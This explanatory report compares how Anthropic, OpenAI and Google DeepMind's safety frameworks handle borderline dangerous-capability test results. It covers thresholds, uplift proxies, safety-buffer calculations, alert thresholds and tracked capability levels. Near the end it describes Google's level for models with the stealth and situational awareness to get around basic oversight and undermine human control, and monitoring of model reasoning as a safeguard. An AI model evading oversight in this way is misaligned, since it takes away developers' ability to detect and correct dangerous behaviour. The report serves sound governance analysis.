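# How AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Treat Borderline Dangerous-Capability Test Results

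## Dangerous-capability thresholds and borderline results

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the model abilities it considers dangerous and commits to protections once a model has them. These are extreme abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out large-scale cyberattacks or automating AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

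Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar ones. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but governments have since started to require developers to write and publish them. OpenAI (2026) has added a separate document explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

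Anthropic (2026), in a post introducing the third version of its policy, describes the original idea as a conditional, or "if-then", commitment in which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. This works smoothly when someone can tell whether the model has exceeded that level, but often nobody can. A result may fall just below the threshold, two tests may give conflicting results, or a test may have become so easy that every new model passes it. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, so how much the framework achieves depends on its rule for doubtful cases.

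### From threat model to safeguards

OpenAI's handling of biological weapons illustrates each step of the usual process. It begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Here the concern is that non-state terrorists with a basic technical background could use a model to make a known biological or chemical threat. From the threat model, OpenAI derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if it gives such novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which is help that makes a real difference to what they could do without it.

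OpenAI then tests the model with dangerous-capability evaluations. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, based on the scores and on how good it thinks the tests were. It then recommends what to do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. If the model is found to have crossed the threshold, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before release. These can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do with it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft.

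Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and define each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to complete such a path. Google treats a model that has reached none of its thresholds as acceptable to develop and release, reasoning that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to the harm. A mistake about whether a model has reached a threshold would therefore lead to the wrong safeguards.

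The three companies use different names for their thresholds.

| Developer | Name of the thresholds | Subjects covered | What follows when a model reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), with some lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. For a CCL, also a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
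| Anthropic | Capability or usage thresholds, each named by a description | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | For weapons, ASL-3 protections or stronger. For the rest, published risk analysis and, for automated research, added security and monitoring |

When OpenAI announced the framework, it said that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

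Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) refers to a set of safeguards against weapons misuse and theft of the model, not to a capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the thresholds in a table beside two columns of safeguards, one for what the company plans to do itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry column on its own. The table has no row for cyberattacks, although both of the other developers set a threshold for them.

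Developers also revise their thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic added a weapons threshold covering help to moderately resourced state programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. Its 2026 table has a single threshold for automated research and describes the weapons thresholds differently. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework too. Three months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described a safety review that a model must pass at each stage, from research to use by employees to release. Readers therefore need to know which version of which policy is in force to interpret a model's distance from a threshold.

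### What a test score stands for

Most of the weapons and cyber thresholds are based on uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Suppose 15% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and 40% can do it when they also have the model. The uplift is 25 percentage points. Developers define "without it" differently. OpenAI compares the novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google uses a baseline without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. An experiment whose control group uses a present-day search engine with built-in AI answers would probably understate uplift by OpenAI's and Google's standards.

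Measuring uplift directly is slow because researchers have to recruit people, split them into groups and watch them work for weeks. Even the best trial relies on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make an actual weapon. Developers therefore use quicker, mostly automated tests as proxies, measuring something that tends to accompany the dangerous capability. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring proxies for whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For each test, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have crossed the capability threshold.

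A proxy can overstate or understate uplift. Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of 200 virology questions. The score is good evidence that the model knows the literature. But a novice in a laboratory also has to notice that a culture has gone wrong, describe the problem well enough to ask about it, and carry out the answer without practised skills. The questions test none of this, so a model with a high score may still provide only modest uplift. A low score may reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. This is why OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might get from a model. The model may also help in some way that no question covers. OpenAI's biological tests examine both what a model knows and whether it can use relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials over the internet.

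Anthropic no longer tries to use preset scores to decide whether a model has passed a dangerous-capability threshold. In its 2026 policy, it says it cannot yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed one, so it asks instead for a strong argument for safety. This is more honest about the state of the science but leaves more to judgement, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

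### When a result is borderline

A result is borderline if it is close to a threshold or leaves unclear which side of it the model is on. This covers three different situations, which need different remedies.

In the simplest borderline case, the model scores just below the threshold. Imagine a developer who has decided that a score of 70 out of 100 on a set of hacking exercises would indicate that a model may have reached its cyber threshold. The new model scores 64, and its predecessor, five months older, scored 45. If the test is sound, there is little doubt that the new model is currently below the threshold, but a little more training or better tools could add the missing six points before anyone runs the test again. Developers deal with this by leaving a gap, or safety buffer, between the level that triggers a warning and the threshold itself.

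A result can be borderline because the data are too few or conflict with one another. For example, a developer might run an uplift trial with 40 novices, in which 6 of the 20 with the model succeed and 3 of the 20 without it do. The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, but because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly minus 10 points to plus 40. The trial is consistent with the model giving novices no help or a great deal. Suppose also that a panel of biologists questioned the model for a week and found it of little use, but it beat most specialists on a question set. No single number can summarize all this evidence. A larger trial would narrow the interval, and the developer might also learn why the biologists' finding conflicts with the question-set result.

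Collecting more data of the same kind will not help when a test has become too easy to tell models apart. Suppose the latest model scores 97% on the virology questions, the one before it scored 96%, and an older model that everyone considers harmless scored 94%. These scores are so close to the maximum that they would look much the same whether the newest model was slightly better than the old one or vastly better. Telling the models apart requires a harder test, which someone must first build.

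Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these passes don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. This delay makes it harder to rely on slower, better experiments to resolve what the quick tests leave unclear.

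Further evaluations can resolve a borderline result. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cyber capability. By 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

### Two errors and the choices open to a developer

A developer judging a borderline result can make two errors. It can miss a danger, treating a model that is over the threshold as under it and releasing the model with safeguards that are too weak. Or it can raise a false alarm, imposing strong safeguards on a model that does not need them. Moving the trigger for stronger safeguards up or down makes one error less likely and the other more likely, so reducing both requires better evidence.

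Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *M* the loss from a missed danger and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Assuming that the safeguards work, applying them gives the lower expected loss when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply safeguards when *p* is above 5%. The ratio could be far larger when a missed danger could lead to mass casualties, and this is the basic case for caution under doubt. But nobody knows *p* precisely, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

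*F* is not always small, either. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it expected the filters that block weapons-related answers to add only moderate computing costs, but warned that they might sometimes interfere with legitimate questions. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its most capable models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the use being monitored. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs also stood idle while engineers moved them to more secure systems. A false alarm can do more harm at a higher threshold. At OpenAI's Critical level, the written guideline is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm there could stop a whole line of research.

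A developer with a borderline result can test more. OpenAI's framework provides for "deep dives", which may involve expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get dangerous help out of the model), laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The Advisory Group can request one when it needs more evidence than the automated tests supply. The framework gives a non-exhaustive list of the group's possible next steps: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or request a deep dive. The list does not include a step for a model whose status is still unresolved after a deep dive.

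A developer can also treat a borderline result as a warning and prepare. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

The developer can go further and apply the stronger safeguards provisionally, before it has determined whether the model needs them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed release under the ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under this kind of rule, usually called a rule-out standard, the stronger safeguards apply unless the developer shows that the model is far enough from the thresholds. A rule-in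 standard requires them only once someone has shown that the model has the capability.

The developer can also proceed as if the model were below the threshold. When the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend nothing further. Google's response plan may include changing the alert threshold itself, provided that staff judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Changing the threshold after a model has reached it is sensible if it was set in the wrong place. But a developer in a hurry would also want to change it, and it can be hard for people outside the company to tell which reason was behind the change.

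## Safety buffers between the warning and the threshold

Developers test their models only at intervals, so a safety buffer has to be wide enough to cover how much a model can improve between one test and the next, plus how much it can improve while the developer builds filters and tightens security after a warning.

Anthropic gave practical reasons for such a buffer in its first policy, in September 2023. Developers train models in discrete sizes, so capability can rise in large steps. Testing a model partway through training takes effort, and a serious test can take a long time because staff will probably have to fine-tune the model first (train it further for the task). A company that meant to stop just short of a threshold could therefore overshoot it. Safeguards also take time to prepare. OpenAI made this point about security in its own framework three months later.

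### Effective compute

A developer needs a unit of measurement to set the width of a buffer. The first policies used effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a new model with three times as many arithmetic operations as its last one, using a method that gets twice as much out of each operation. The new model has six times the effective compute of the old one, because the old method would have needed six times as many operations to reach the same performance.

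Developers can't observe the gain from better algorithms directly, so they infer it from performance. Anthropic suggested tracking cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text held back from its training. Suppose that under the old method, loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation. If the old model has a loss of 2.00 and the new one a loss of 1.83, the new model has (2.00/1.83)^20, or about 5.9, times the effective compute. Small errors in measuring loss matter a lot, since a reading of 1.82 would have given about 6.6.

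Google used a similar definition in 2024. Its measure combines model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and computation into one figure using scaling laws, formulas for how performance improves with larger models and more training data. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. By May 2025 Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. This should track dangerous abilities more closely than general text prediction, but Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

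### Test intervals and buffers in the first policies

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test after every 4x increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required one every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company aimed for a 6x buffer, so a test should set off a warning when a model still needs six times its current effective compute to become dangerous. It made the buffer larger than the 4x testing interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

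Anthropic then had to turn this gap into a test result. For its tests of autonomous action, it set the trigger at success on 50% of a set of tasks, which it described as a conservative figure chosen to provide the buffer. But the gap is measured in effective compute. To know that a 50% pass rate was 6x below the danger level, Anthropic would have needed a reliable forecast of how scores rise as effective compute increases.

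The policy also set out what would happen after a trigger. If the necessary security measures were already in place, training could continue under them. Otherwise Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test was set too conservatively and the model was far from the danger level, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

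OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval, calling for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It gave no numerical buffer. Instead, its restrictions applied when a model reached a risk level or when OpenAI forecast that it would. In one example scenario, staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and now project that a model will reach Critical cyber risk within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI then stops training the model until adequate protections are in place. People preparing safeguards can see from such a forecast how many months they have. But if the model reaches the risk level sooner than forecast, there is no fixed buffer to fall back on.

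Google's first framework, in May 2024, aimed to test models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google promised tests that a model would trigger before it came within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. The minimum buffer therefore equaled the testing interval. If a model triggered the tests before the right protections were ready, Google would pause further development or release, or add other measures, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching the critical level without those protections.

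### How large the buffer has to be

We can calculate whether numbers like these leave enough time to prepare safeguards after a warning. Let *I* be the factor by which effective compute grows between tests, *g* the factor by which it grows in a year, *m* the number of months needed to prepare the safeguards, and *B* the buffer.

In the worst case, a model is just below the warning level when the developer tests it. By the next test its effective compute has grown by a factor of *I*, and only then does the developer get a warning. While staff prepare the safeguards, effective compute grows by a further factor of *g*^(*m*/12). The model will still be below the threshold when the safeguards are ready only if

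*B* ≥ *I* × *g*^(*m*/12)

Suppose a developer tests at every 4x increase in effective compute, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and safeguards take three months to put in place. Effective compute grows by 10^(3/12), or about 1.78x, in those three months, so the buffer has to be at least 4 × 1.78, or about 7.1x. A 6x buffer is too small because the latest possible warning would leave only 6/4, or 1.5x, which growth would use up in about 2.1 months.

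The tenfold rate is an assumption. Anthropic uses a similar figure as an illustration in its July 2026 policy, where tripling both computation and algorithmic efficiency gives 9x growth in a year. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, or 81x. The table shows the buffer needed at different rates if tests come at every 4x increase.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Safeguards take 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
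|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.4x | 5.3x | 6.9x |
| 10x | 4.8x | 7.1x | 12.6x |
| 81x | 5.8x | 12x | 36x |

A 6x buffer is enough at all three rates if preparation takes one month, but too small even at the slowest rate if it takes six. The buffer has to grow when progress speeds up, so one set in a slow year could be too small in a fast one. If AI systems accelerated AI research, a fixed buffer would cover fewer months just when the developer's staff had more to do.

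The calculation assumes that training continues while staff prepare the safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, training would have stopped after a trigger unless the security measures were ready, so the buffer mainly had to cover the time needed to run the tests. Anthropic later aimed to run them in about a month, which at tenfold growth requires a buffer of 4.8x, so 6x was adequate by this standard. The 2.1-month limit matters to a developer that wants to keep training, or that would find a pause so costly that it might look for reasons to avoid it.

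Google's margin was smaller. With a 6x interval between tests and a buffer of the minimum size, a model that narrowly missed triggering the warning on one test could already be at the critical level by the next. Pausing then would be too late to keep the model below that level, although it could still prevent release. Allowing a month for testing at tenfold annual growth would have required a buffer of about 7.3x.

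A yearly growth rate also doesn't show how quickly a model improves during a single training run. If a run lasts 100 days, adds effective compute at a steady rate and ends at 10 times the previous model's level, it reaches 4 times that level on day 40 and 6 times on day 60. If the previous model was just below the warning level, the developer gets its warning on day 40 and has 20 days left, not two months. Real runs are less regular, and Anthropic noted that partway through a run, performance may not rise in proportion to computation. But a developer that wants its buffer to be large enough during training has to plan for the fastest growth it expects.

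Testing more often reduces the buffer needed. With OpenAI's testing interval of 2x effective compute, tenfold annual growth and three months of preparation, a buffer of about 3.6x would be enough. But a developer with limited staff may have to make each round of testing less thorough to test that often.

### When improvements come after pretraining

The calculation works only if dangerous capability rises in step with effective compute. This is most plausible for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. It is less plausible for post-training, which in these policies includes better prompts and added tools as well as later fine-tuning, because post-training can make a model much better at a task with little additional computation.

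The first policies partly allowed for this. Anthropic and Google both tracked months of fine-tuning as well as effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model also included any model that post-training could make dangerous for less than 1% of its total training cost.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required a full assessment after a 4x increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. It measured these improvements in calendar time because the company had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. Six months would therefore count the same whether or not researchers had found a powerful new training method in that time.

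OpenAI reported in April 2025 that advances in reasoning (training models to work through a problem before answering) were letting it release better models more often than ever. It said these advances could unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods required. In that case, a trigger based on computation would come too late, because a model could gain a dangerous ability while its measured effective compute had risen by much less than 4x.

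Under Google's April 2026 framework, staff check for new capabilities after a post-training run. They look at general benchmark scores and at characteristics such as the model's size and origin, and may also run a lighter version of the dangerous-capability tests. Google generally treats versions from the same foundational training run as one model. But one example it gives of an important capability increase is a new version reaching a critical level that the previous version had not reached, so its rules cover a model crossing a threshold without a new foundational run.

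This evidence comes from the companies' own policies, not from experiments comparing effective compute with skill at cyberattacks or weapons work. It is good evidence that effective compute misses some improvements, since the companies know how they build their models and have changed their procedures to catch those improvements. It does not show how large the missed improvements are in the areas that matter most.

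Even modest ones would have a large effect on the buffer. Suppose that post-training between two tests helps a model as much as multiplying its effective compute by *p*, and that the measurement misses this gain. The requirement becomes

*B* ≥ *I* × *p* × *g*^(*m*/12)

If *p* is 3, the earlier example requires a buffer of about 21x instead of 7.1x. With a 6x buffer and a 4x interval, a *p* of only 1.5 would use up the rest of the buffer before anyone began preparing safeguards. *p* probably also differs between subjects. A round of training on programming problems might help with hacking as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute, but hardly help with growing a virus. A single buffer for the whole model would then be too small for cyberattacks and needlessly large for biology.

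### What replaced the fixed numbers

Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer in October 2024, just over a year after introducing it. According to the change log in Anthropic's current policy, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. The company kept the 4x interval but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because it had found that testing every three months led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The longer interval is reasonable if more thorough tests find dangers that quick ones miss, but it also gives post-training improvements twice as long to accumulate between tests.

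In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic then described the gap in words. A model could stay under ordinary safeguards if it was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training methods. Anthropic said this left headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products in the months after testing. Staff also had to forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests. If a model was just barely below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could, but did not have to, limit further training to less than the usual 4x until ASL-3 measures were in place. This would make up for a small buffer by shortening the interval. Anthropic admitted that its forecasts were informal and very difficult to make.

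The July 2026 policy contains neither a numerical buffer nor a test interval measured in effective compute. Anthropic instead promises to publish a Risk Report, a detailed account of its models' dangers and safeguards, every three to six months. Between these reports, it will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For certain models used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules set when Anthropic must publish an analysis, but not how close a model can get to a threshold before work on safeguards must begin.

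A buffer matters less than it used to for known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic now plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections continuously and so doesn't need early warning to prepare them. Buffers are still needed for thresholds that require protections a company has yet to build, such as security strong enough to stop the best-resourced attackers.

Google still uses the term "safety buffer" but no longer attaches a number to it. Its current framework requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds. Both responses fit the calculation, since more frequent tests reduce *I* and a lower alert threshold increases *B*. But Google says only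 that it "may" do these things, and an outsider cannot work out when it should without figures for the buffer or the expected rate of progress.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI measures the capabilities it tracks during each covered deployment and also runs tests during development. It publishes the findings with each frontier model release, so frequent releases keep the interval between published results short. But when a company holds a model back for months, as can happen with its most dangerous ones, outsiders may have no new results when they would most want them.

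### Safety margins under the EU code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on complying with the European Union's code of practice and California's law, says that OpenAI incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If the remaining risk is acceptable with these margins, OpenAI may approve the model for further development, internal use or release. It documents its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they might stop being valid.

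The buffers of 2023 and 2024 measured only how far a model's capability was from a threshold. A developer that considers the remaining risk also needs a margin for safeguards that work less well than expected. For models with advanced AI research abilities, Google's staff can similarly consider how much a model's capabilities might improve after the assessment and how likely someone, or the model itself, is to get around the safeguards.

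OpenAI gives no figure for its margins. Its one example is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This protects against an inconclusive test but does not guarantee time to prepare the stronger safeguards. One test could show that a model is clearly below a threshold and the next could fail to rule out a crossing, and the company would then need the safeguards immediately. To provide that time, a developer would have to rule out a crossing until its next test and through the months of preparation after it.

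## Early-warning tests and alert thresholds

A safety buffer is useful only if staff can tell when a model has entered it, so a developer has to define the buffer by a test result. In its early work, Anthropic called the dangerous capability a red line and the test level set below it a yellow line. A model that has crossed the yellow line does not yet have the dangerous capability but is close enough that the company has to act.

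Anthropic's 2023 tests of autonomous action set a yellow line, or early warning, at passing 50% of the tasks. A model that fails half of the tasks probably lacks some of the skills it would need to operate dangerously on its own. A threshold of 100% would give the warning too late, because a model that passes every task may already have those skills.

### From a warning level to a score

Whether a model reaches an alert threshold such as 50% depends on how the developer defines passing a task. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on one attempt in five. It has a 20% chance of passing if testers give it a single attempt, but an 89% chance if they give it ten and count any success. The same model could therefore score far below a 50% threshold under the first rule and well above it under the second.

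Chance also affects the result. Suppose a test has 40 tasks, the mark is 20, and a model has the same independent chance of solving each task. A model that solves half the tasks in the long run, and so is exactly at the yellow line, will still score below 20 about 44% of the time. One that solves 60% in the long run will score below 20 about 7% of the time, and one that solves 40% will set off a false alarm about 13% of the time. Adding tasks would reduce the last two figures, but the first would stay close to half however long the test was.

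Most developers run several tests for each danger, so they also need a rule for combining the results. If passing any one of five tests sets off the warning, the 40% model will trigger a false alarm about half the time. If a model has to pass all five, the 60% model will fail to trigger the warning about a third of the time. These figures assume that the tests are independent. Real tests overlap, which makes the difference smaller, but a developer could still change how often its warning goes off without changing any pass mark. In its 2024 framework, Google said that a model would trigger a response when it passed "a set of early warning evaluations", but didn't say how many tests a model had to pass.

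### OpenAI's indicative thresholds and deep dives

OpenAI's indicative thresholds, like Anthropic's yellow lines, are scores that staff choose before they test a model. Anthropic set its yellow line below the dangerous level of capability, whereas a model that reaches an indicative threshold may already have reached the capability threshold. For early warning, OpenAI relies on forecasts and on its promise to begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross the capability threshold.

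OpenAI chose automated tests partly to keep up with its more frequent model releases. It runs them on every model covered by the framework before release, and the report to the Safety Advisory Group includes anything that should affect how the group interprets the scores, such as doubts about a test's method. For the combined biological and chemical category, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category, because biological weapons could do more damage. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology could therefore get a reassuring result.

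OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that are over the threshold, and recall is the share of models over the threshold that the test flags. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, four of which are over the threshold, and the test flags six, including three of those four. Its precision is 3/6, or 50%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. Lowering the score needed to flag a model might catch the fourth, but it would probably also flag more models that are under the threshold.

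Calculating either figure requires another way to find out which models are over the threshold. In-depth assessments such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies can provide this, but they cost much more than an automated test.

A developer that runs deep dives only on high-scoring models will find false alarms but not the models that the automated test missed. OpenAI says it will run deeper investigations periodically to validate its automated tests, which could also expose missed models if some of the investigations cover low scorers. Its framework sets no schedule for these checks. Under the framework, outside evaluation also depends on whether OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing and whether a suitable evaluator is available.

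OpenAI's Advisory Group weighs an indicative score alongside the other evidence, which is sensible when a test has a known fault. But this means a score above the threshold commits OpenAI only to reviewing the result, not to requiring safeguards.

The framework also applies only when a release could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in an existing safeguards report. Once OpenAI has accepted safeguards for High biological capability, another model at the same level may not need a new determination, and the relevant test becomes the one for Critical. OpenAI can therefore stop using an indicative threshold even though models continue to cross it.

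### Google's alert thresholds

Google broadened its early warning with each revision of its framework. In the first version, from May 2024, it planned to give its early-warning tests a specific "pass" condition. Meeting that condition would mean that a model might reach a critical capability level before staff ran the tests again. Google would then write a response plan based on the results and on how it intended to release the model.

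In February 2025, Google renamed the pass condition an "alert threshold" and added a step between an alert and the response plan. Staff would first assess how close the model was to the critical level and analyse the risk, consulting internal and external experts as needed. If the available safeguards might not be enough, the plan could include stopping release or further development until better ones were ready. If the model was still quite far from the critical level, the plan could instead add more tests to show when stronger safeguards became necessary.

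In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, released in September 2025, Google allowed alerts for AI research ability to rest on evidence about the company's own progress rather than on test scores. It also dropped the sentence about stopping release or development from the framework's description of response plans. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described this version as Google's most comprehensive approach so far and said it drew on lessons from using earlier versions.

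In version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, Google extended the option of using expert assessments and other information, alongside test results, to the alert thresholds for every critical level. Google says it sets these thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

Suppose a new Google model reaches the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Staff first have to work out how close it is to the critical level, because the alert alone doesn't show this. They may bring in specialists to judge whether the model would help with a real attack as much as it did in the exercises. If they find that it has reached the critical level, Google must assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place, write a safety case and have an internal body approve both before it can release the model externally. If the model is below the critical level but close to it, Google will usually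 apply some of the same safeguards early under its response plan. If the model is still far from it and the risk is acceptable, Google may decide that the alert threshold needs changing.

Moving from a pass mark to a mixture of evidence means that staff who have watched a model find flaws in real software don't have to ignore what they saw because the model scored low on a set of hacking exercises. This is an advantage because the exercises can become too easy or omit a skill that turns out to matter. But experts can also talk themselves out of an alert more easily without a fixed score. Outsiders can't tell which has happened unless Google publishes both the scores and the reasons.

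The current rules also give little detail about who takes part in the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that Google does not specify when it will involve outside experts or what information they will get. Google also does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. These details could matter as much as the score after a borderline alert.

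### Public, fixed and binding

How much a warning limits a developer depends on whether outsiders can see the pass mark, whether the developer has to set it before testing, and whether a model that reaches it triggers a particular response.

| Warning | Is the pass mark public? | Is it set before testing? | What must the developer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yellow line, 2023 | Yes, for autonomous action: 50% of tasks | Yes | Pause training unless the security measures are ready |
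| OpenAI's indicative threshold, 2025 | The framework gives no scores | Yes | Have the Advisory Group review the result and decide |
| Google's alert threshold, 2026 | The framework gives no scores | Yes, but it can rest on expert judgement and Google may adjust it | Assess how close the model is and form a response plan |

Anthropic's yellow line was the most restrictive of the three. Anyone could compare a published score with the 50% mark, and the policy set out what had to happen next. Anthropic could replace a test it judged too conservative, but only by amending the policy, which made the change visible. The company has since dropped preset scores, so its current policy contains nothing as easy to check.

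OpenAI fixes its thresholds in advance, which should stop staff from choosing a convenient one after seeing the result. But outsiders can't verify this unless OpenAI publishes the thresholds beforehand. Keeping the tests themselves secret is easier to justify, since questions about weapons could help someone make one, and a published test can leak into the next model's training data. Neither reason applies much to thresholds, since a company could announce that 140 correct answers out of 200 will prompt a deep dive without revealing any questions.

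Google must respond to an alert, but it has wide discretion over how, and more than it had in 2024. It originally promised to pause or take other protective steps if safeguards weren't ready. In February 2025, it changed this to say that a plan "may involve" a pause. The current version's rules on alerts don't mention a pause, although Google still can't externally release a model that has reached a critical level for weapons or cyberattacks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

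If a warning automatically stops a costly training run, staff have a reason to set its threshold high or choose harder test tasks. A warning that leads only to an investigation is less disruptive, so a company can set the threshold lower and accept more false alarms. Google's design could therefore give earlier warnings than Anthropic's did, depending on where Google sets its alert thresholds, which its framework doesn't specify.

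### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026 Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are easy to confuse with alerts because both come before a critical level. An alert means the model may soon reach a critical level, while a TCL means it already has an ability that could cause significant damage, though less than the severe damage that defines a critical level. According to the update to Flynn and colleagues' announcement, TCLs are meant to help spot less extreme risks sooner.

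When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google staff prepare for a danger that the next version may pose. When it reaches a TCL, Google has to assess the present risk with safeguards in place and judge it acceptable before external release. The process resembles the one for a critical level, but is meant to be proportionate to the smaller harm and does not require a safety case. Google uses early-warning tests to see how close a model is to either kind of level, but defines alert thresholds only for critical levels.

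One of the two TCLs covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if the help it gives people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of an attack causing significant but not severe harm. The critical level concerns the same people but severe harm. For example, a model might be able to help someone make a poison that could kill a few people in one building, but not anything that would spread. That model might reach the TCL without coming close enough to the critical level to set off an alert.

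Google doesn't define where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, as the GovAI analysis notes. It's therefore hard to say how many deaths would separate the two levels, or to design a test that distinguishes them. A question set might show that a model can explain how to make a toxic substance, but the number of people the substance could kill depends largely on how much an attacker produces and how they release it.

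The other TCL covers situational awareness, which is the ability to find out and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth, which is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

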